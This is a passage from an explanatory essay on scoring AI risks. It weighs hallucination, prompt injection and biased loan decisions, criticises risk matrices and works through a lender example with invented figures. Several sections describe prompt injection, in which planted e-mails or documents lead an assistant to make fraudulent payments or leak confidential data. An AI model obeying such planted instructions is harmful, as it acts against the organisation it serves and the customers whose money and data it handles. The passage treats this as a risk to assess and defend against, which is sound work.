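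Their argument shows that hallucination could have all four features, not that it already does. It depends on the claim that falsehoods cause collective harm by eroding trust, and the surveys don't show that they do.

The opposing view is that hallucination is ordinary error on a large scale. Newspapers, websites and friends are also wrong sometimes, so the number of false AI answers means little without a comparison. If assistants were wrong 10% of the time and the pages people would otherwise read were wrong 15% (invented figures), switching to assistants would reduce the number of falsehoods people read, even though the assistants still produced millions. The NPR and NewsGuard test made this kind of comparison, but it covered only 30 questions about propaganda.

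Assistants also have benefits that a count of errors omits. In the surveys Simon describes, 64% of people said they used AI because it gave faster and easier answers, while only 21% said it was more reliable than other sources. AI can also correct false beliefs. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) reports an experiment in which about 2,200 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with a chatbot. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

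This is a strong reply to anyone who measures harm by the number of false answers, but it has two weaknesses. A popular model may give the same false answer to everyone who asks, whereas different newspapers tend to make different mistakes, so readers can compare them. The people harmed are also often not the people who benefit. The time that millions of users save does not help a person whom a chatbot falsely accuses of a crime, or an applicant whom every employer's model rejects.

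## How can the three risks be scored together?

An organisation with a limited budget has to compare the three risks to decide which to tackle first. The usual tool is a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one axis and impact on the other, each divided into five levels. The assessor rates a risk on both scales, finds its cell and often multiplies the two ratings to get a score from 1 to 25.

Singapore's Agentic Risk and Capability Framework, by Khoo and colleagues, uses five-point scales of this kind. One of its worked examples is "Researcher", a hypothetical agent that searches the web and writes reports. Prompt injection through malicious websites gets 4 out of 5 for impact, because a manipulated agent could cause damage beyond the system and harm the company's reputation. It gets 5 out of 5 for likelihood, because the attack has been demonstrated in real cases and the attacker needs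 no access to the system. Hallucination gets the same two ratings, because accuracy is a core feature of a research tool and studies show that models tend to invent facts about the specialised topics its users ask about.

Hallucination and prompt injection both score five for likelihood, but on different kinds of evidence. The hallucination rating reflects how readily models make mistakes in ordinary use, while the injection rating reflects how easy the attack is, which doesn't show how often anyone will attempt it. The equal ratings therefore don't mean the two failures are equally frequent.

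In Khoo and colleagues' framework, the company sets a minimum rating for impact and another for likelihood, instead of multiplying the two ratings. Only risks that reach both minimums need specific controls. For Researcher, the minimums are 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood, which cut 38 applicable risks to 10. This saves work, but it also drops any risk with an impact of 5, the highest rating, and a likelihood of 3. A company could avoid this by keeping every risk with an impact of 5. A company that makes decisions about people would also have to add biased prediction to the draft register, which has no separate entry for it, although the framework lists "biased decisions" as a hazard. Nobody has yet evaluated the framework empirically.

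### The faults of risk grids

Cox (2008) showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that a typical grid may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. One reason is that each cell covers a wide range. The UK's National Risk Register, for example, has likelihood levels of below 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and above 25%. Suppose an impact of 4 means a loss between $1 million and $10 million. A 6% chance of losing $1.1 million and a 24% chance of losing $9 million then share a cell, although the second expected loss is about 33 times as large.

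A grid can also rank two risks in the wrong order. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) repeats an example from Cox and colleagues about two fuel leaks. The first spills an ounce five times an hour, and the second spills ten pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, both would arguably get the highest frequency rating, but the first would be a "medium" risk and the second a "high" risk, even though the first releases 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the second.

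Multiplying the ratings adds another distortion. Krisper points out that they are only ranks, like places in a race, so their product has no clear meaning. Suppose each level on both scales represents a quantity ten times the one below. If a risk's likelihood falls from 5 to 3 and its impact rises from 1 to 3, its expected loss stays the same, but its score rises from 5 × 1 = 5 to 3 × 3 = 9. Adding the ratings would give 6 in both cases, because adding levels on such scales corresponds to multiplying the quantities they represent.

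Cox found that grids can be "worse than useless", leading to worse decisions than choosing at random, when frequent risks are mild and rare ones are severe. Hallucination, prompt injection and biased prediction often fit this pattern, since most false answers do little harm while a successful attack or a class action is rare and expensive.

Krisper concludes that organisations should avoid risk grids. Cox recommends using them cautiously and explaining the judgments behind them. The main argument for keeping grids is practical. Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021), in *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, note that a grid shows many risks at a glance and prompts risk managers to think through what could happen and how they might respond. Some organisations also have to use one to comply with a regulation or standard.

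Sutherland and colleagues tested how well people understand grids in two online experiments with 2,699 participants. A grid was not always better than a short paragraph of text. People understood grids better when the labels showed how steeply the scale rises, such as 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 instead of 1 to 5. The experiments measured comprehension, mostly of hypothetical flood risks, and did not test whether organisations that use grids make better decisions. A grid is therefore a reasonable summary for a meeting, provided that anyone who has to spend money on the result can see the numbers behind each rating.

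### A lender's assistant in dollars

Suppose a lender uses one AI assistant to answer customers, read incoming email and rank loan applicants. All the figures in this example are invented.

- **Hallucination:** the assistant gives 200,000 answers a year, of which 1% are materially wrong. Of those 2,000 wrong answers, 5% cost the lender $500 each.
- **Prompt injection:** each year there is a 5% chance that an attacker uses a planted e-mail to steal $4 million.
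- **Biased prediction:** each year there is a 2% chance of a discrimination claim that costs $10 million.

The table compares the expected losses with grid scores. It uses the likelihood levels from the UK register and puts a chance of exactly 5% in the higher level. An impact of 2 means a loss of $10,000 to $100,000, and each higher level starts at ten times the level below, so a 5 means $10 million or more.

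| Failure | Calculation | Expected loss per year | Grid score (likelihood × impact) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 200,000 × 1% × 5% × $500 | $50,000 | 5 × 2 = 10 |
| Prompt injection | 5% × $4 million | $200,000 | 4 × 4 = 16 |
| Biased prediction | 2% × $10 million | $200,000 | 3 × 5 = 15 |

The scores make hallucination look more than half as serious as injection, although its expected loss is only a quarter as large. Lowering the chance of theft from 5% to 4.9% would cut the injection score from 16 to 12, well below the score for bias, but reduce the expected loss by only $4,000. Hallucination scores 10 if the assessor rates a year of errors, but 5 if they rate a single $500 error. The minimum likelihood of 4 that Khoo and colleagues set for Researcher would exclude the $10 million claim from the assessment.

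Expected loss is also more useful than a grid score for choosing controls, because the lender can compare how much a control reduces the expected loss with how much the control costs. Suppose a $10,000 check against the written policy prevents 80% of the costly false answers, and a $100,000 security system halves the chance of theft. The check saves $40,000, a net gain of $30,000, while the security system saves $100,000 and only breaks even. A lender that addressed the risks in order of grid score, highest first, would buy the security system first.

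### What the average hides

The three expected losses add up to $450,000 a year, but the lender will almost never lose that amount. If the theft and the claim are independent, the chance that neither happens in a given year is 0.95 × 0.98, or about 93%.

| What happens in the year | Probability | Total loss, including false answers |
|---|---|---|
| Neither theft nor claim | 93.1% | About $50,000 |
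| Theft only | 4.9% | About $4.05 million |
| Claim only | 1.9% | About $10.05 million |
| Both | 0.1% | About $14.05 million |

If the assessment is accurate, the chance of seeing neither event is about 70% even over five years. A manager could therefore see only $50,000 years and conclude that the risk was exaggerated when it wasn't.

Injection and bias have the same expected loss but different worst cases. A lender with $6 million in reserve could survive the theft but not the claim, so it has good reason to put bias first. The two events may also be linked, for example if weak management makes both more likely. In the extreme case, where the claim happened only in a year with a theft, the chance of losing $14 million in one year would rise from 0.1% to 2%, but the expected losses would not change.

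The hallucination figure looks more dependable, provided that errors are independent. The lender can then expect between about 80 and 120 costly errors in most years, a loss of $40,000 to $60,000, and insurers find predictable losses like this easier to cover. Errors are not independent when the assistant tells every customer the same false rule. Suppose one question in ten is about repaying a loan early, and there is a 10% chance each year that an outdated policy document makes all 20,000 of those answers wrong. If the assistant made no other mistakes, the average error rate would still be 1% and the expected loss still $50,000. But the lender would lose nothing in nine years out of ten and $500,000 in the tenth.

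### How much depends on a guess

The 5% chance of theft is the least certain number in the example, and the ranking changes when it does.

| Yearly chance of theft | Expected loss from injection | Position among the three |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $40,000 | Last |
| 5% | $200,000 | Joint first, with bias |
| 10% | $400,000 | First |

The lender's own history would hardly help it choose between these rows, because five years without a theft would be plausible under all three. The probability would be 95% if the yearly chance of theft were 1%, 77% if it were 5% and 59% if it were 10%.

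The lender may not need to know the chance precisely. If it limits the assistant's payments so that a thief can take at most $500,000 before someone intervenes, the expected loss is $25,000 at a 5% chance and $50,000 at 10%. Injection then ranks no higher than hallucination in any row of the table. An assessor can use this kind of sensitivity test to find decisions that make sense across the plausible range and inputs that deserve more research.

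*ASTRA* (Aggarwal, Basotia and colleagues, 2026), a risk framework for India that covers education and lending, goes further and argues that organisations often cannot estimate the probability of AI failures accurately but can and must assess their severity. This is good advice for rare attacks but less convincing for hallucination, where a random sample of answers gives a usable error rate. Severity can also be just as uncertain as probability when it depends on a court's ruling. An assessor who ignored probability entirely would have no reason to prefer a control against a likely $4 million theft to a control against a nearly impossible theft of the same amount.

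### Counting each loss once

Entering the $10 million discrimination claim under both "legal" and "financial" would raise its expected loss to $400,000 and make bias look twice as serious as injection. The lender might then spend money on the wrong problem because its form has two categories for the same loss.

The assessor can record the claim only once by giving it a single row and splitting its $10 million cost into parts, such as $7 million in compensation, $2 million in legal fees and $1 million for replacing the model. Profit lost from departing customers belongs in the row only if the $10 million does not already include it.

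Some kinds of double counting are harder to spot:

- **Two failures, one event.** If a planted e-mail makes the assistant state a false interest rate, the loss could go under injection or hallucination. It should go under injection, where the episode began, with a note in the other row.
- **Market value.** A fall in a listed lender's share price already reflects the fines and lost sales that investors expect, so adding those costs to the fall counts them twice.
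- **Insurance.** The register should record the full loss and the expected insurance payment separately. Otherwise one person may deduct the payment from the loss and another may deduct it again from the total.

### Harms that profit should not offset

The $200,000 for biased prediction measures the lender's expected loss, not the harm to applicants. Suppose 10,000 reliable borrowers from one ethnic group apply each year, and the model wrongly refuses 8% of them, compared with 5% of reliable borrowers from other groups. It then wrongly refuses 300 more of them than it would at the 5% rate. If enforcement weakened and the chance of a claim fell from 2% to 1%, the lender's expected loss would halve, but those 300 people would still go without a loan.

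Netting losses against savings makes the problem worse. If the assistant saves the lender $1 million a year in staff costs, subtracting the $450,000 of expected losses leaves a gain of $550,000, a figure that doesn't show the 300 refusals. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) similarly object to reducing an assessment to a single number because it obscures the differences between risks and how each one affects society. They report results by category of harm instead.

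The lender can do the same by keeping a separate record of harm to people in its natural units. The record would include how many reliable applicants the loan model refuses, which groups they belong to, how serious the consequences are and whether an appeal can reverse them. The relevant groups depend on the country. Aggarwal and colleagues note that Western catalogues of risk omit caste bias, and that many Indians use initials to hide the caste their names would reveal. They would also count missed benefits as a risk, such as when a farming tool helps large farms but not smallholders with poor internet connections.

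A separate record needs a limit so that the lender knows when to act on it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) includes severe harm to human rights and equality in its definition of intolerable risk. The paper is mainly for developers and regulators of the most advanced models, but a lender can also use two of its recommendations, which are to set limits with a margin of safety and to supplement numerical estimates with a qualitative assessment. If the lender will not accept a gap of more than 3 percentage points in wrongful refusals, and its measurements could be off by 1 point, it should act when the measured gap reaches 2. The 3-point gap in the example already calls for action.

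Every limit implies a price. If the lender could prevent the 300 refusals for $600,000 a year and chose not to, it would in effect have decided that preventing each one was not worth $2,000. This is a reason to keep the separate record, because it lets directors see the choice they are making, which they might never notice from a single net figure.

### Scenarios, simulations and probabilistic risk assessment

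The lender's 5% chance of theft needs some basis. Scenario analysis supplies one by breaking the event into steps that people can examine separately. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, describe a version that combines how often an attack starts, the probability that each step succeeds and the size of the resulting harm. Suppose attackers send the lender 20 tailored e-mails a year. The filter misses 10% of them, the assistant obeys 5% of those it reads, and the payment checks fail to stop half of the resulting transfers:

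20 × 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.05 thefts a year

This is close to a 5% chance of at least one theft. The lender can test the filter and the assistant, so only some of the inputs are guesses. If the payment checks missed a quarter of transfers instead of half, the risk would halve.

The calculation is misleading if the 5% comes from a test on ordinary attacks, because an attacker skilled enough to evade the filter may also be better at persuading the assistant. If the assistant obeys 20% of the e-mails that get past the filter, the estimate rises to 0.2 thefts a year. Jackson, Raman and colleagues report that most current models assume their inputs are independent and that this assumption is rarely justified. Accounting for the links between inputs takes a lot of work, because a model with five inputs has ten pairs that might be related, and one with ten inputs has 45. Bayesian networks can represent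 these links by making the probability of each step depend on earlier ones, but they require even more estimates. A set of scenarios also leaves out attacks that nobody has imagined, so its total may be closer to a minimum than to a best estimate.

Simulation uses ranges instead of single figures. In Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), a widely used cybersecurity method, the assessor estimates ranges for the frequency of attacks, the system's vulnerability and the size of losses. A computer then draws random values from those ranges to calculate the total loss in each of thousands of simulated years, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation. The result is a loss exceedance curve, which shows the chance of losing more than any given amount. Even without ranges, the lender's figures give three points on such a curve. In a given year, the chance of losing more than $1 million is 6.9%,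 more than $5 million is 2% and more than $12 million is 0.1%. Directors can compare these figures with what the company can afford.

Ranges matter because thefts vary in size. Suppose nine thefts in ten cost $1 million and the tenth costs $31 million. The average is still $4 million and the expected loss is still $200,000 a year, but the lender has a 0.5% chance each year of a loss three times the size of the discrimination claim. A simulation's smooth curve can look authoritative even when its inputs are guesses.

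Probabilistic risk assessment comes from industries such as nuclear power and aerospace, where engineers work out how failures of known parts could combine into an accident. Wisakanto and colleagues adapt it for AI, which can fail in ways that nobody listed in advance. Assessors trace how a system's capabilities, knowledge, and access to tools and data could each lead to harm. They also work backwards from possible harms to their causes. Then they rate each pathway's severity and likelihood in broad bands, record their evidence and assumptions, and reconcile their differences through a structured discussion.

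Wisakanto and colleagues describe one pathway in which an indirect prompt injection starts with a planted document and ends with a leak of confidential data. Another begins with skewed medical diagnoses, which accumulate as use grows and spread as other hospitals adopt similar models. A pathway like the second one probably wouldn't show up in a lender's own accounts. The method takes a lot of work, and its broad bands bring back some of the grid's coarseness. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that giving bands is more honest than giving exact probabilities for events that have never happened.

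| Method | What it adds for the lender | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario analysis | Shows which step to strengthen | Misses scenarios nobody thought of |
| Simulation | Shows the chance of a ruinous year | Can make guesses look precise |
| Probabilistic risk assessment | Traces harm beyond the company | Takes a lot of work and gives only broad bands |

The lender doesn't need all three methods for every failure. Simple multiplication is enough for independent false answers. Scenario analysis suits the theft, with a simulation if the possible losses vary widely. The wider search is most useful for the ranking of applicants, where much of the harm falls on outsiders. Jackson, Raman and colleagues recommend comparing several imperfect models, though their workshop of 22 experts dealt with catastrophic misuse, not bias. Two models may give different expected losses but show that the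 same control would reduce the loss most, which is often all the lender needs to know.

### How good are the inputs?

Each failure has its own kind of test, but no test gives a complete risk estimate. A benchmark or the lender's own sample can measure the rate of false answers, but not the share of them that cause a loss. Red-team results don't show how many real attackers will try. An audit can measure a gap between groups, but the chance of a $10 million claim also depends on whether applicants notice the gap and sue.

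Expert judgment usually fills these gaps. It works best in a structured process with a trained facilitator, which is slow and expensive. Some researchers have tried using language models in place of the experts. Jackson, Raman and colleagues consider this promising but warn that it is circular, since the estimates come from the same kind of system whose risk is being assessed.

Incident databases record real events, but their counts can misrepresent how common different risks are. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes four filters that an incident must pass before it appears in a database. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognise that AI caused it and report it, and the database then has to pick up the report. The pass rates multiply. Suppose, with invented figures, that embarrassing chatbot errors pass the four filters at successive rates of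 90%, 90%, 80% and 80%, and biased loan decisions at 20%, 50%, 30% and 80%. The database would then record about 52% of the chatbot errors and 2.4% of the biased decisions. If the two were equally common, the chatbot errors would appear more than 20 times as frequent.

The real filters favour dramatic, clearly AI-related harm to English-speaking consumers, such as a shocking chatbot reply that spreads on social media. Bias cases that reach court have only a moderate chance of inclusion, and most people whom a model wrongly refuses never go to court. Harm that builds up slowly is also easy to miss. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that such harm rarely produces a single event that anyone can report. It also notes that databases may record related events separately, so the number of entries may exceed the number of distinct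 failures.

Trends over time are no more reliable. Trout and colleagues describe two opposing biases in the AI Incident Database, which relies on the media and volunteers. Reports increase when AI gets more public attention, but individual failures get less coverage as the technology becomes routine. They suspect that underreporting has a much stronger effect. The databases also contain little information about cost. Popchanovska and colleagues had one news article for each entry, and an article written in the week of an incident can't include a settlement reached two years later. Allmendinger and colleagues could see what companies disclosed but not what their incidents cost, so they could not tell whether an undisclosed incident had been expensive.

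Incident databases are therefore useful for finding scenarios the lender has overlooked, but not for filling in the likelihood column. For that, *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends audit data from the organisations that use AI and logs of near misses, which are failures caught before they took effect. If the lender records every false answer and suspicious e-mail that its staff stop, as well as the total number they check, it can calculate a rate. Airlines have long had a confidential system for reporting such events, but most users of AI have nothing comparable.

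### When to score the risks again

A yearly review is too slow if the lender changes its assistant every month, and unnecessary if nothing has changed. The experts at the workshop generally agreed that new evidence should trigger an update, not just the calendar. Khoo and colleagues recommend regular reviews of the register, which can catch gradual changes that trigger no alert. The lender can combine the two approaches by listing in advance which changes require which tests.

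| Change | What the lender should check again |
|---|---|
| The supplier updates or replaces the model | All three failures, using the same test questions, attacks and applications as before |
| The assistant gains a tool, such as the ability to make payments | The worst loss an attacker could cause, before anyone switches the tool on |
| A new group starts using it, such as customers who write in Spanish | The false-answer rate and the treatment of applicants in that group |
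| The number of answers or applications rises sharply | Expected losses, and whether staff can still check the output properly |
| Researchers or criminals find a new kind of attack | The filter and the chance that the assistant obeys |
| A court or legislature changes the law | The likelihood and cost of a claim, but not the separate record of harm to applicants |
| Staff catch a serious near miss | The assumption that should have prevented it |

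This only works if the lender has written down its assumptions. Each input should have a source, a date, a person responsible for it and a note of what would make it obsolete. For example, "$4 million maximum theft" is valid only while the assistant's payment limit stays the same. If another team raises the limit without telling the assessor, the register will be wrong.

The register also needs a version number. In their summary of the Researcher example, Khoo and colleagues list RISK-053 and RISK-054 among the ten risks that need controls, but their draft register ends at RISK-046. The codes may come from an earlier edition, but readers can't look up those two risks, and a company that made the same mistake might not know which controls it had decided to adopt.
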